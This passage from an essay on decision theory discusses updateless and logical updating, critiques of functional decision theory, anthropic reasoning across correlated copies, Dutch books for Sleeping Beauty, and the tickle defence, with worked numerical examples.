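Soto's first objection comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that no sharp boundary separates statements that are true by meaning alone from statements that are true because of how the world is. On Quine's view, our beliefs form a web, and experience could lead us to revise any of them, even our beliefs about logic. If so, an agent can't sort everything it learns into computed and observed facts.

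The reader replied that the agent's design can distinguish observations, which arrive through its senses, from computations, which it works out internally. This distinction is precise, but it makes the agent's choice depend on where a piece of hardware is. An agent that reads the digit off a pocket calculator has made an observation, so it pays in the logical mugging. If somebody builds the same calculator into the agent, the agent refuses to pay.

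Another reply in the discussion gives a better test, which is whether an agent with unlimited computing power could work out the fact. It could work out any digit of pi, but not how an unseen coin landed. By this test, the digit on the calculator's display is a computed fact wherever the calculator is. Some cases are still mixed. If a mathematician of uncertain reliability says that the digit is 8, the agent has to separate what it learns about her from what it learns about pi. The distinction is hard to apply in such cases, but Quine's argument doesn't show that it is useless for making decisions.

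### What if others commit anyway?

The second objection is that other agents may not accept the same restriction. In the game of Chicken, an agent that works out that the other driver is committed to daring will swerve and get nothing. Oddly, it might refuse to swerve if it saw the other driver dare, because it is updateless about what it sees.

Soto would gladly forgo commitments based on logical facts if he were sure that everyone else would. But agents may start with very different priors and commit before their beliefs converge. He also says that the correct decision theory can't settle which arrangement they should converge on, because they may disagree about which theory is correct. The reader asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, because Soto's cases looked more like warnings against it.

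The payoffs given earlier for Chicken suggest that the exploited drivers would lose little. Suppose drivers meet at random, and some always dare while the rest find out what the other driver will do and yield if necessary. By the earlier calculation, committing to dare stops being an advantage once 1 in 19 drivers are committed, and both kinds of driver then average about 4.7. Yielding drivers would get 5 if nobody were committed, so they lose about 0.3.

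If a crash meant a loss of 10 instead of 90, drivers would gain by committing until a third of them had done so, and committed and uncommitted drivers would both average about 3.3. The losses would also be larger if committed drivers could recognise each other and avoid crashing. So the objection is serious where conflict does little harm or committed agents can coordinate, but it doesn't show that agents who update on computations generally do badly.

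### Planning and keeping to the plan

Under the middle position, an agent still hands over $100 when it knows the coin landed tails. Many philosophers would object that an agent should evaluate its options by what it believes now, whether it formed those beliefs by looking or by thinking.

Philosophers distinguish three ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best, then abandons it if something else looks better later. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will later want to do and considers only plans it will carry out. A resolute chooser makes the best plan and keeps to it.

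Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging charges $1,000 to play, before it tosses the coin.

| Chooser | Pays the fee? | Pays $100 on tails? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | yes | no | loses $1,000 |
| sophisticated | no | does not play | $0 |
| resolute | yes | yes | gains $3,950 on average |

The naive chooser pays the fee because it plans to hand over the $100, but the predictor foresees that it won't. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it wouldn't hand over the money either, so it declines to play. It is dynamically consistent, meaning it never makes a plan and then fails to follow it.

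Dynamic consistency is weaker than reflective consistency. Dai pointed out that if a sophisticated chooser could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. It therefore follows its plans without endorsing how it chooses them. Some philosophers similarly ask whether a decision theory recommends itself.

Philosophers dispute whether this counts against sophisticated choice. Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would, and a critic replied that this definition assumes what it should prove. Some philosophers also compare a person's earlier and later selves to different people. A group of people can predictably end up worse off even though none of them is irrational, so perhaps the same is true of one person over time. Even if it is, the agent still ends up worse off, and it has a reason to rewrite itself if that would avoid the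 loss.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory that evaluates policies and refuses to condition on certain observations. The thesis presents this refusal as a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances. For example, a driver in the desert can trust a traveller who won't reconsider her promise once she reaches town.

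### Schwarz's case against FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) using an example in which a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

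Putting numbers to the example makes it less damaging to FDT. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, a policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that the blackmailer targets a refuser by mistake. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if that chance is below one in a million, so Schwarz's victim is extremely unlucky. If the blackmailer were wrong 1% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and an FDT agent would pay.

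The LessWrong user dxu argued instead that the victim can't be sure she is the actual victim, because she might be a hypothetical one whose response the blackmailer is considering. Refusing would make it likely that she is hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could change this. Dxu's answer has some force if the blackmailer runs a simulation detailed enough to have the victim's experiences, but none if he just judges her character.

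Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, because they get into fewer bad situations. But he would rather compare how agents do in each situation, however it arose, and CDT agents usually do better on that comparison.

This disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. *Coherent Care* distinguishes theories that advise an agent from theories that help somebody design one, and argues that the design view gives a better definition of a decision problem. A blackmail victim wants advice about her present situation, while a designer must choose an agent's responses before knowing which situations it will meet. Barnett separates the question of what to build from the question of what is rational, so on his view agents that refuse blackmail may be worth building even if refusing is not rational.

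Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different preferences. In his version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both twins serve five years if they confess and one year if they stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a twin cares equally about both sentences. If her twin stays silent, her silence reduces the total from ten years to two, and if her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. So she stays silent while still following CDT. Similarly, a proud enough victim would refuse blackmail. But this agent still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because such cases practically never arise in our world.

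In his hardest example for FDT, a man is deciding whether to have children. Children would make his life miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to not existing. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have existed, so FDT tells him to have them, even though CDT agents in his position lead happier lives.

One commenter answered that the story can't go back forever, because some ancestor must have had children for another reason. So the case is impossible if every father certainly followed FDT. If the father only probably reasoned the same way, FDT at least makes the man's existence more likely. Schwarz meant the uncertain version, and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there. The answer depends on whether one also counts the people who would never have existed. It is hard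 to see why a man who knows he exists should count them, unless he already accepts that he should choose as if he didn't know.

Schwarz also asks why FDT needs to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes", which avoids logical counterfactuals because such agents could exist. A predictor would expect such an agent to one-box. But supposing that one twin is a different kind of agent doesn't by itself change the other, so the theory would still have to specify which other agents change too.

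### Which prior should the agent use?

The man deciding about children considers a time before he existed. An updateless agent has to decide how far back to go, and a real agent doesn't start out updateless, because it has already learned a great deal when it first comes across the idea.

One answer is to use the beliefs the agent has when it adopts updatelessness. An agent that adopts it today will pay on coins whose outcomes it learns later, but not on a coin it already knows landed tails. Nor would it have to pay because of a mathematical fact it already knows, such as 2 + 2 = 4. But two people with the same knowledge could choose differently because one of them adopted updatelessness a year earlier. The cut-off set by a designer's knowledge can also make people with the same knowledge choose differently.

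Dai wasn't satisfied with this answer. He imagined someone who resolves today to adopt updatelessness with today's prior if they eventually decide it is correct. Once they decide that, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and that it was only an accident that they hadn't. Dai saw nothing to stop them from going back to their beliefs at fifteen instead.

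The reply was that there is no mistake to correct. The fifteen-year-old might have wanted a different policy, but the adult no longer has the fifteen-year-old's beliefs and never committed to that policy. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that an agent should do what it would have committed to, even if it never made the commitment. Dai thought people can't settle the matter by consulting their decision theory, because they don't follow a precisely defined one.

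Clifton, who helped to develop open-minded updatelessness, proposes that we follow our best estimate of what an ideal agent would expect. Under this principle, stated in *Whose expected value?* as Ideal Reflection, we should expect a quantity X to be greater than a quantity Y if and only if we expect the ideal agent's expectation of X to be greater than its expectation of Y. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that an ideal agent would value a policy at 100 and a 30% chance that it would value the policy at 0. Our estimate of the agent's valuation is 70, so we should prefer this policy to one we are certain the agent would value at 60.

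Clifton says that if we think the ideal agent is updateless, we should estimate how it would evaluate our policies by its prior. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, it would value paying at $4,950, so we should pay. In the logical mugging, the result depends on what the ideal agent knows. If it knows all of mathematics, then before we calculate the digit, we think the agent is equally likely to value paying at $10,000 or at −$100, so our estimate is again $4,950. Once we find that the digit is even, we know that the agent would value paying at −$100, so we should refuse.

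The proposal therefore leads to the middle position, because calculating doesn't change the ideal prior, only our estimate of what it implies. But the principle doesn't identify the ideal prior. Clifton accepts that it is very unclear how to form beliefs about that prior, but notes that it is also unclear how to form them about an ideal agent that updates.

### Wyeth's challenge to consistency

In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth argued that UDT takes the demand for consistency too far. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability show that if someone's degrees of belief are inconsistent, or change in the wrong way when she learns something, another person can offer her bets that are certain to lose her money. They don't show that her prior is sensible. Bayesians can usually tolerate this because people with different but reasonable priors tend to come to agree as they learn. An updateless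 agent doesn't correct its prior in this way, which was also Demski's worry about broad priors.

Wyeth thinks going back further makes this worse. Before an agent existed, it knew nothing except perhaps what pure reason could tell it, whereas humans developed their theories of agents by observing the agents around them. He objects most strongly to also using early logical beliefs. An agent that did so could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

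Wyeth's alternative is for an agent to use EDT to choose policies for the future, based on everything it currently knows. It would commit to one-boxing if it expected to meet a predictor, and each time it rewrote itself it could use all the mathematics it had learned so far. But it might start rewriting itself as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing. Wyeth recognises this problem and suggests that the agent might need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself. He also accepts that the resulting agent might not follow any simple theory.

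The middle position addresses Wyeth's complaint about mathematics, but not his complaint about priors. An agent that updates only on computations can still give too much weight to a world like Demski's Lizard World, no matter how much it observes. Wyeth's alternative avoids this, but it doesn't help an agent that never expected the problem it now faces.

### Reasoning as a kind of learning

Philosophers have also tried to describe rational agents who don't know every logical truth. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why one can't just require a person to respect obvious inferences. If each step of a proof is obvious, she would have to consider each line at least as probable as the line before it, and therefore the conclusion at least as probable as the premise, however long and surprising the proof is.

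They therefore give a person several probability functions, one for each kind of situation she might have to choose in. Someone may know how to spell "dreamt" but fail to think of it when a crossword asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. Similarly, a person has to recognise an obvious logical connection only when she is attending to the sentences involved. When she attends to new sentences, she learns how they are connected and updates all her probability functions on what she has learned. She should choose what to think about next by expected utility.

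In their example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he can't see this at once. Suppose he first gives it a 20% chance of being true. If he accepts immediately, his expected gain is £15. If he works out the answer first and bets only if the sentence is true, his expected gain is 0.2 × £95 = £19, so he should work it out if the effort costs him less than £4.

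Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, treats logical and empirical learning even more alike, since both rule out personally possible worlds. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing she has seen or worked out so far rules it out, so it may contain a contradiction she hasn't noticed. Her probabilities are irrational only if some alternative would do better in every world that is still personally possible for her.

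This gives an agent a coherent state of belief from before it worked out the digit, which ordinary probability theory didn't provide. It also weakens the case for the middle position, because computed and observed facts now change the agent's beliefs in the same way. Pettigrew finds that they differ only in the resources needed to learn them. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that one should gather information whenever the expected improvement in one's later choices outweighs the resources used. An ideal agent that could reason instantly and without using resources should therefore know all of logic, but it might still have to use resources to observe the world.

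Good's theorem assumes that information affects the agent only by helping it choose. That assumption fails in the logical mugging, where the agent does better on average if it doesn't calculate the digit. In Elga and Rayo's model, an agent could decide to think about something else, but only before it knew the digit. Neither the theorem nor the model gives an agent that already knows the digit a reason to act as if it didn't.

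## Do copies that check the same fact count their evidence twice?

An agent that updates on what it learns can make bad decisions even when nobody is predicting it, if it has many correlated copies. Paul Christiano showed this with a bet on a mathematical statement X, for example that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. The agent gives X a probability of one half and checks it on a calculator that shows the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random. The calculator shows "true", and somebody offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. An agent on its own should refuse, because it is only 99% sure of X and would lose $9.01 on average (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01).

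### The calculator case

Now suppose the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this choice, each with its own calculator. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings, not about who wins them. The copies that saw "true" all reason the same way, so if one of them bets, they all do.

- If X is true, 0.99N copies saw "true", and together they win $0.99N.
- If X is false, 0.01N copies saw "true", and together they lose $10N.

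An EDT agent that has updated on the display is 99% sure that X is true. It values betting at 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about $0.88N, and accepts. If a lost bet costs $L instead of $1,000, the agent accepts when 0.99² > 0.01² × L, which means any L below 9,801. It therefore bets as if it were 99.99% sure that X is true.

Under the prior, betting is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, or about −$4.5N, so an updateless agent refuses. It accepts only if 0.99 is greater than 0.01 × L, so the loss L must be less than $99. Odds of 99 to 1 are right for a calculator that is right 99% of the time.

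The first agent has used the display's evidence twice. It raised the probability of X from 50% to 99%, and then also took into account that 99 times as many copies are betting if X is true. Christiano would drop the first step and keep the second, because an EDT agent that cares about all its copies has to count them. On his view, updating already happens within the agent's calculation of expected utility, so the agent shouldn't also update beforehand.

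The agent goes wrong because X is a single fact that all the copies share. Suppose each copy checked a different statement. About half the copies would then see "true" whether or not the agent's own statement was true, and 99% of those copies would be right. The agent couldn't infer from its own result how many copies were betting, so it would count its evidence only once. If each copy tossed its own coin, some would similarly get heads and others tails, but a mathematical statement is true for all of them or for none. An empirical fact about the whole universe, such as how fast it expands, would cause the same error.

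One reader thought the mistake was to ignore the copies that saw "false". If those copies bet against X whenever the agent bets on it, all the copies together win $0.99N and lose $10N whether or not X is true, so the agent refuses the bet. This gives the right answer, but only if somebody also offers a bet to the copies that saw "false".

### A calculator that showed something else

Nesov had earlier asked what an agent can infer from a calculator's answer about a world in which the calculator gave a different one. In his puzzle, the agent must answer on a test whether a formula Q comes out even or odd. The two seemed equally likely before a calculator that is right 99% of the time showed "even". A predictor then asks the agent to consider the same situation, but with the calculator showing "odd". The agent chooses an answer, and the predictor will write it on the test sheet in that world.

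Writing whatever the calculator shows in each world scores better on average than writing "even" in both. This is true although Q is the same formula in both worlds, so if it is even here, the other calculator must have made a mistake. By the prior, the calculator shows "odd" correctly with probability 0.495 and wrongly with probability 0.005. If a right answer earns 100 points, writing what the calculator shows earns 99 points on average, compared with 50 for writing "even" in both worlds.

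As with logical coins, the result depends on how the predictor chooses. A reader considered a predictor that visits a random world and copies its answer into the worlds where the calculator shows the opposite. With copying, the answers are either all correct, with probability 99%, or all wrong, with probability 1%. The average score is also 99 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer either policy.

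Nesov wanted to contrast knowledge gained by looking with knowledge gained by thinking. If the agent had proved that Q is even, the proof would seem to hold in the other world too. A calculator's display seems to count as evidence only in the world where the calculator shows it, although the proof and the display concern the same logical fact.

### Which observers should the agent count?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what to conclude from being one of several observers. In their standard example, Sleeping Beauty, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. "Halfers" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, because she was going to wake either way. "Thirders" say one third, because only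 one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) sets out the main rules for such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who have her evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, she multiplies it by the share of observers in some reference class who have her evidence. That class can be as large as all observers or as small as those with exactly her evidence. With the smallest class, the share is 1 in every world where someone has her evidence, so she rules out only the worlds where nobody does.

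In the calculator case, let M be the number of observers in the universe, the same whether or not X is true.

| Rule | Weight if X is true | Weight if X is false | Probability of X after seeing "true" | Largest loss an EDT agent risks to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-indication | 0.99N | 0.01N | 99% | $9,801 |
| self-sampling, largest class | 0.99N/M | 0.01N/M | 99% | $9,801 |
| self-sampling, smallest class | 1 | 1 | 50% | $99 |

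With the smallest class, an EDT agent bets correctly but still gives X a probability of one half after seeing a reliable calculator show "true". If it were the only agent in the universe, the same rule would raise the probability to 99%, because the agent could rule out every world in which its calculator shows "false". Its beliefs about arithmetic therefore depend on how many copies it has, though its bets do not.

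### Bets that always lose

The error can also expose an agent to a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni adapts one from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, in which a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With convenient amounts, she wins or loses the following.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bets on waking | −$19 | +$6 twice |
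| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

She accepts the first bet because it is worth $1.50 on average. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she believes when she wakes that she makes the same choice on both days. The second bet then seems worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she accepts that too. A thirder who follows CDT refuses the second bet because she counts only today's $6. A halfer who follows EDT also refuses it.

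Briggs generalised this into two safe combinations, CDT for thirders and EDT for halfers. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study versions of both combinations for games in which players forget. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses the combination of EDT and halfing to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is unsuited to Beauty's problem.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that the second combination is not safe either. Beauty now wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can take a bet that gains 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it is the opposite colour. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another bet that gains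 9 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour and loses 24 if it is grey.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so "opposite" has a probability of two thirds. The white and black rooms are alike in every way that matters, so if she accepts here, she expects to accept in the black room too. Under EDT, the bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She ends up with 22 − 24 = −2 if the coin lands "grey" and −20 + 18 = −2 if it lands "opposite".

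When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out the only case in which accepting in a black room would have lost money, so she counts what her other self can win but not what it can lose. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer replies that this would be like seeing someone treat the person on their left kindly and learning nothing about how they would treat a person on their right. The result also holds without memory loss. If two Beauties who reason alike and share a bank account replace the two awakenings, they can lose money in the same way.

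Conitzer concludes that EDT is at fault. An EDT agent can instead stop updating on observations. Under the prior, always accepting the second bet is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so the agent refuses it and keeps the first bet, which is worth 1. Giving up updating seems better than giving up EDT for anyone who wants to cooperate with correlated copies, because the reason to cooperate is that the agent counts what its copies do.

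A reader of Christiano's case found a version with proofs. Two unrelated statements each have a probability of one half, and X is the claim that both are true. Half of the copies try to prove the first statement and half try to prove the second, and each copy succeeds if its statement is true. A copy that succeeds should raise its probability for X from 25% to 50%. But it also notices that all the copies succeed if X is true, and only half of them if X is false. If it thinks that all the successful copies choose alike, it will risk up to $2 to win $1 by betting on X. By the prior probabilities, there is a one in four chance that both halves bet and win, and a one in two chance that only one half bets and loses, so only risks of up to $1 are worth taking.

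No calculator makes a mistake here, and everyone observes only that their own proof succeeded. The reader thought the argument against updating was weaker for logical facts, because the situation is less common and a copy has to see its choice as linked to the choices of copies that proved something else. Conitzer also assumes that choices are linked in the case of the two rooms, and the assumption is just as plausible here.

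### Buying a ticket and copying oneself

In a stranger example from Lukas Finnveden, an agent wants as much money as possible to go to a charity. It can donate $10 now, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 and donate any winnings. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so the agent should donate the $10. But it can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself, in whatever state of mind it likes.

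Suppose the agent plans to buy the ticket and, only if it wins, create 1,000 copies with the evidence it has now. There will be 1,001 such agents if it wins and one if it loses. By the self-indication assumption, its probability of winning, given this plan, is

(1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 10.01 / 11,

or 91%. The plan therefore seems worth $91, and an updating EDT agent buys the ticket. Yet copying itself afterwards does nothing to the draw, and the charity still gets $1 on average.

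Clifton agrees that this is bad but blames EDT. The agent chooses the plan because having such a plan would be good news about the lottery, just as paying in the termite case would be good news about the house. An FDT agent considers what depends on its choice, and the draw doesn't, so Clifton expects it to donate the $10. He leaves open whether someone could construct a similar case against FDT.

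Lewis made the same complaint about EDT in 1981, accusing it of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but not because of Newcomb's problem, where FDT gives the same answer as EDT. This supports part of Clifton's diagnosis, since a theory can recommend one-boxing without treating every piece of good news as a reason to act.

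But the diagnosis doesn't apply to the calculator case. An agent that updates to 99% and then intervenes on the output of its decision function still finds that 0.99N copies bet if X is true and 0.01N if it is false. It calculates the same $0.88N as the EDT agent, although it isn't choosing for the sake of good news. This doesn't trouble Clifton, because he doesn't find the high odds in the calculator case obviously wrong, and certainly not clearly worse than acting on the prior. So his remedy works against Finnveden's plan, but anyone who thinks 99% is the right answer in the calculator case needs a different remedy.

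### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni argues that an EDT agent may update. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet, because she can see that taking both bets loses money. If she can't, then on waking she has evidence that tails is more likely, and her choice settles what she does on both days. She should act on both considerations. The loss is certain only from the point of view she had on Sunday and no longer has.

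He also finds it odd to choose one's beliefs to suit one's decision theory. On the opposing view, someone who switched from EDT to CDT would have to start updating, even though she had learned nothing about the world. Whether she should update would also depend on how much she cared about others. In the calculator case, a selfish EDT agent that updates gets the odds right because it ignores what its copies win.

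Another reply is that not updating can lead to undercounting. DiGiovanni imagines ten people in a room. A coin toss determines whether all ten get red jackets or only one, chosen at random, does. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that wins, say, $5 if there is one jacket and loses $1 if there are ten. By the smallest-class rule, a person with a red jacket still gives each outcome a probability of one half. If she cares only about herself, the bet seems worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2, so she accepts. But before anyone had a jacket, the bet was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. A person who only partly expects the others to choose as she does can make a similar mistake.

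This is a good objection to using the smallest reference class with EDT, but not to being updateless. If she chooses her policy using the odds she had before the jackets were handed out, she refuses. DiGiovanni acknowledges that an updateless EDT agent chooses the same way whichever rule it uses to form beliefs about who it is.

Beauty can allow for her second awakening in the probabilities or in the payoffs, but she gets the wrong odds if she does both. A critic compared the rules to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Both recipes work, but that doesn't mean one must add red twice. DiGiovanni answered that updating and EDT have different jobs, since updating concerns what is true and EDT concerns what to do. This is a fair reply about beliefs, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about the bets.

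People defend refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging in the same way, by saying that the other outcome didn't happen. This defence is less persuasive in the calculator case. An agent that takes a series of such bets on unrelated statements, and considers each separately, will be right about 99% of the statements and still lose an average of $9.01 per bet in the actual world. It could prevent this by committing in advance to refuse, as DiGiovanni recommends when an agent has the chance, but it would then have to set aside its updated calculation to avoid an ordinary run of losses.

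### Could CDT avoid the problem?

An agent could also keep the update but stop counting its copies. A CDT agent in the calculator case considers only its own bet, and accepts losses of up to $99. It usually defects against its twin, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study whether different beliefs about who it is could change that. If an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a simulation inside the predictor, then one-boxing might cause the predictor to fill box B, which makes one-boxing worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

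Cooper and colleagues extend this to a wide range of problems, including some where a twin's choice depends on the agent's in complicated ways. They prove that, under certain conditions, CDT permits the policy that was best in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies, and the conditions exclude some cases in which a small change in the agent's policy causes an abrupt change in another party's behaviour.

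*Operationalizing FDT* gives a case that shows why some people still reject CDT. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times, and each copy can press a button. Each press costs the agent $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. A CDT agent treats the other two copies' choices as fixed. Those copies are identical, so either both press or neither does, and its own press never affects whether it gets the $1,000. It therefore doesn't press, although it would end up with $997 if all three copies pressed. A commenter replied that CDT can accept the best policy if the agent may randomise, but it can also accept never pressing.

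### Inside and outside the agent

Using FDT doesn't by itself prevent double counting. Hebbar expects FDT agents to double count by default, because an FDT agent also treats what many agents do as a result of its own choice. His logical do-operator doesn't help, because the agent's choice doesn't determine X. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula does give the right odds, but only because its agent never conditions on what it observes.

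Hebbar therefore adopts the usual fix for both theories. The agent never updates on observations, but it updates to some extent on logical arguments, since otherwise it couldn't learn what its policies lead to. An external calculator's answer is an observation, so the agent must leave the probability of X at one half. If it works out the same answer in its head, it may raise the probability. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether there is a better one.

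It is arbitrary because where a calculation happens doesn't cause the double counting. Suppose each copy works out X in its head and makes a random error 1% of the time. The numbers are then the same as in the calculator case, and an EDT or FDT agent that updates on its own reasoning will again risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Now suppose all the copies use external calculators with the same fault, so they all show the right answer or all show the wrong one. The number of copies that see "true" then no longer favours X, and an agent can update on the display without counting it twice.

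A better line would depend on how the copies' results are connected, but an agent often can't tell whether its errors are unique to it or shared by every copy. The case of the two proofs shows that the difficulty remains even with perfect reasoning.

Double counting is also a problem for the middle position, which is to update on computed facts but not on observed ones. If X counts as computed because unlimited computing power could settle it, the agent updates on the calculator's display and counts that evidence twice. If X counts as computed only when the hardware that computes it is inside the agent, the agent bets correctly when the calculator is on the desk but wrongly when the same calculator is built into its head.

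## Do copies still cooperate once each has thought the problem through?

An EDT agent cooperates with her twin because her own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. Thinking the problem through may remove this reason. While she deliberates, she finds out what she believes and wants and where her reasoning is heading, and from this she learns a good deal about her twin. If she learns everything about the twin that she could have learned from her own act, cooperating gives her no further evidence that the twin will cooperate, and she may as well defect for the extra $1,000.

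### The tickle defence

Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence and mostly use it to defend EDT in cases such as the smoking lesion, where EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a case in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if Newcomb's predictor has put the million in box B. Once you know whether you have felt it, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

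Predictors don't usually cause tickles. But the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a thoughtful agent always has a substitute, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. A lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by making her want to. If she has noticed the desire, she has already had the bad news, and lighting a cigarette doesn't add to it. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the conclusion as

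P(S | A and T) = P(S | T),

where S is the state of the world, A is the agent's act, and T is a full description of her beliefs and desires, known as a metatickle.

The argument is less convincing for twins. They share the way they get from beliefs and desires to a decision, as well as the beliefs and desires themselves. An agent may know exactly what she believes and wants without having worked out which act this leads to. While this logical uncertainty lasts, her choice is still evidence about the result of a calculation that her twin is also doing. It stops being evidence for her only once she has worked out what she will choose.

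### How much correlation does EDT need?

A little uncertainty is enough for her to go on cooperating. Let a be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and b the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. With the payoffs given earlier for the twins,

- cooperating is worth 1,000,000a;
- defecting is worth 1,001,000b + 1,000(1 − b) = 1,000 + 1,000,000b.

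Cooperating is therefore better if a − b is more than 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point. Newcomb's problem has the same threshold, since a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time gives a gap of 50.05% − 49.95%, or 0.001.

Suppose the other agent has a chance s of going through exactly the same reasoning and making the same choice, and otherwise chooses independently. Then a − b = s, and EDT recommends cooperation if s is greater than 1 in 1,000.

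The threshold is this low because the twin's cooperation is worth a thousand times as much to the agent as her own defection. It is higher in a game where mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 2a and defecting 1 + 2b, so a − b has to be above 0.5. How much self-knowledge an agent can acquire before she stops cooperating therefore depends on the payoffs.

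### Deliberation as a process

Eells's argument doesn't explain how an agent comes to know her own beliefs, which change as she thinks. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this change as a continuous process. The agent starts with some probability p that she will two-box. She keeps comparing the two acts by EDT, and p rises when two-boxing looks better and falls when one-boxing does. Skyrms also assumed that her choice gives her less evidence about box B as she becomes more certain what she will choose. The gap a − b, which here is the difference between the chances that box B is full given each act, shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

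Suppose the gap is 4p(1 − p) and she starts undecided, at p = 0.5. One-boxing looks far better, so p falls. When p reaches about 0.00025, the gap is only 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again. She stays there, almost certain that she will one-box but never fully decided. She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts more than 99.975% sure of it. So deliberation doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

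Huttegger objects that this agent stops thinking too early. The two acts look equally good to her, but her choice is still evidence about the box, so she could learn more about herself that bears on the decision. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as long as there is one, however sure she is of her choice. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap is below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she moves towards it until she is certain she will two-box. This happens from almost any starting point, so he concludes that adequate deliberation does reconcile EDT with CDT.

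David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows herself never faces a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well. Huttegger replies that one should compare the best versions of the two theories. He accepts that they may still differ if the agent believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by deliberating. He says such an agent doesn't act "with integrity", because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice.

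That description seems wrong for an agent with limited computing power. Although only her beliefs, desires and rule influence her, a predictor with a faster computer can know what they lead to before she does. Huttegger's deliberator is an idealised agent whose thinking uses no resources.

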